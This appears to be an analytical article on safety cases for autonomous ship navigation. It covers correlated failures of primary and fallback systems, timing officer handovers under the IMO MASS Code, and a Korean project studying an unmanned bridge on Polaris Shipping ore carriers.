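Assuming that failures are independent is most harmful when the company relies on a backup. Suppose the ship's fallback also fails in 5% of calls. If it fails independently of the handover, both fail in about 0.09 × 0.05, or 0.45% of calls. If the same blackouts also make the fallback fail, both fail in at least 4% of calls, roughly nine times as often. A safety case that multiplied the two failure rates would greatly understate this risk, even though each rate was correct.

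Under paragraph 7.9 of the MASS Code, protective measures should take account of foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and should consist mainly of independent layers. The Society of Maritime Industries recommends checking that simultaneous power failures do not defeat safety measures that rely on duplicate systems. The most convincing check is to cut the main power during a practice handover, in sheltered water with a tug nearby, and see what still works, because a calculation includes only the shared causes of failure that somebody has thought of.

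### Trials with real people

Under the MASS Code, the company should submit a verification and validation plan that covers, among other things, high-risk functions, unexpected inputs, system failures and fallback states. The list does not include how quickly and how well people take over. Elsewhere, IMO provides for remote operators to help validate systems in realistic scenarios, but doesn't mention the officer who may have to come from a cabin to take over. A flag state would do well to ask for the plan to include timed handovers.

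IMO recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale trials, but doesn't allow simulation to replace them. For handovers, testers can use a simulator to create a near-collision safely and see whether the navigator understands it, but they need a ship to measure how long a sleeping officer takes to wake, dress and climb the stairs.

The company can then add the two times, but the total may cover a smaller percentage of officers. If 99% of officers reach the bridge within five minutes, and 99% understand the situation within six more, at least 98% will be ready within eleven. This holds even if the officers who wake slowly also think slowly, because at most 1% can exceed each limit.

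Trials at sea can be run without putting the ship at risk. A provisional certificate allows a ship to operate while testing continues, with extra protection such as a different mode of operation from the final one. An officer could keep watch on the bridge throughout, while the ANS calls a colleague who hasn't been told when to expect the call.

False calls can supply many of the 299 surprise calls needed to show that 99% of handovers are on time. With a false-call rate of 1% per hour and a bridge that is empty for eight hours a day, a ship produces about 29 false calls a year. Ten similar ships would produce nearly 300. If the company timed each response and asked the officer a few questions about the traffic, it could use these calls as evidence. The times would also reflect any slowing among officers who had lost trust in the system after repeated false calls.

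Readers can learn little about handovers from the share of a voyage that the ANS navigated alone, although it is the easiest trial figure to advertise. On a 40-hour voyage, 99% leaves 24 minutes of human navigation, which could be one long takeover or 24 short ones. Records from Japan's MEGURI2040 voyages, or from any other trial, would be most useful as a count of handovers and interventions, listed separately. Each entry should give the reason, the time available, the time taken and whether the crew knew it was coming.

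The proof can also go out of date. A major software modification should lead to a new survey, but a change of crew does not, even though the timings came from the old crew. If the company writes its assumed response times into the concept of operations, having a crew that can't meet them counts as a change that the flag state may have to review.

### An empty bridge on an ore carrier

A Korean project is now working on many of these questions for a real class of ship. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that four companies agreed in June to study leaving the bridge empty on one of Polaris Shipping's ore carriers, which can carry about 325,000 tonnes. The bridge would be empty only on deep-sea passages under defined low-risk conditions.

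Polaris will study how its ships operate and gather data on its crews, including their response times. Avikus, which makes autonomous navigation systems, will define how the system should work and what it needs. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will identify changes to the ship's design, and ABS will review safety and compare the concept with existing rules. The partners plan to publish the results.

Polaris also intends to use its operating data to set the boundary between a manned and an unmanned bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. This is a sound approach because the limits would follow from what the crew can do. Suppose the slowest officers need 12 minutes to take over and decide, and the ship has to start turning three miles from whatever is ahead. At 13 knots it covers 2.6 miles in those 12 minutes, so the bridge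 could be empty only where the ANS can reliably detect a drifting fishing boat 5.6 miles away.

The existing data, such as the times in the Gdynia survey, come from ships where an officer is on the bridge to brief whoever arrives, so the times are probably too short for an empty bridge. The partners need to stage calls in which the officer arrives to find only the screens, while a colleague stays out of sight to keep the ship safe.

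Choosing the quietest part of the ocean makes each night safer but gives officers less practice at taking over. If the ANS needed help once in 1,000 hours and the bridge was empty for eight hours a day, a real call would come about every four months. Many officers could finish a tour of duty without one, so the company would have to provide nearly all their experience through drills and simulators.

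The Maritime Executive also mentions the potential to reduce labour hours. Polaris could use those hours to give its officers more rest, which should make them quicker to respond, or it could sail with fewer officers. With fewer officers, the person on call would have more work during the day and fewer colleagues to relieve them after a night of interrupted sleep. The published response times will therefore mean little unless they come with the crew's size and working hours.
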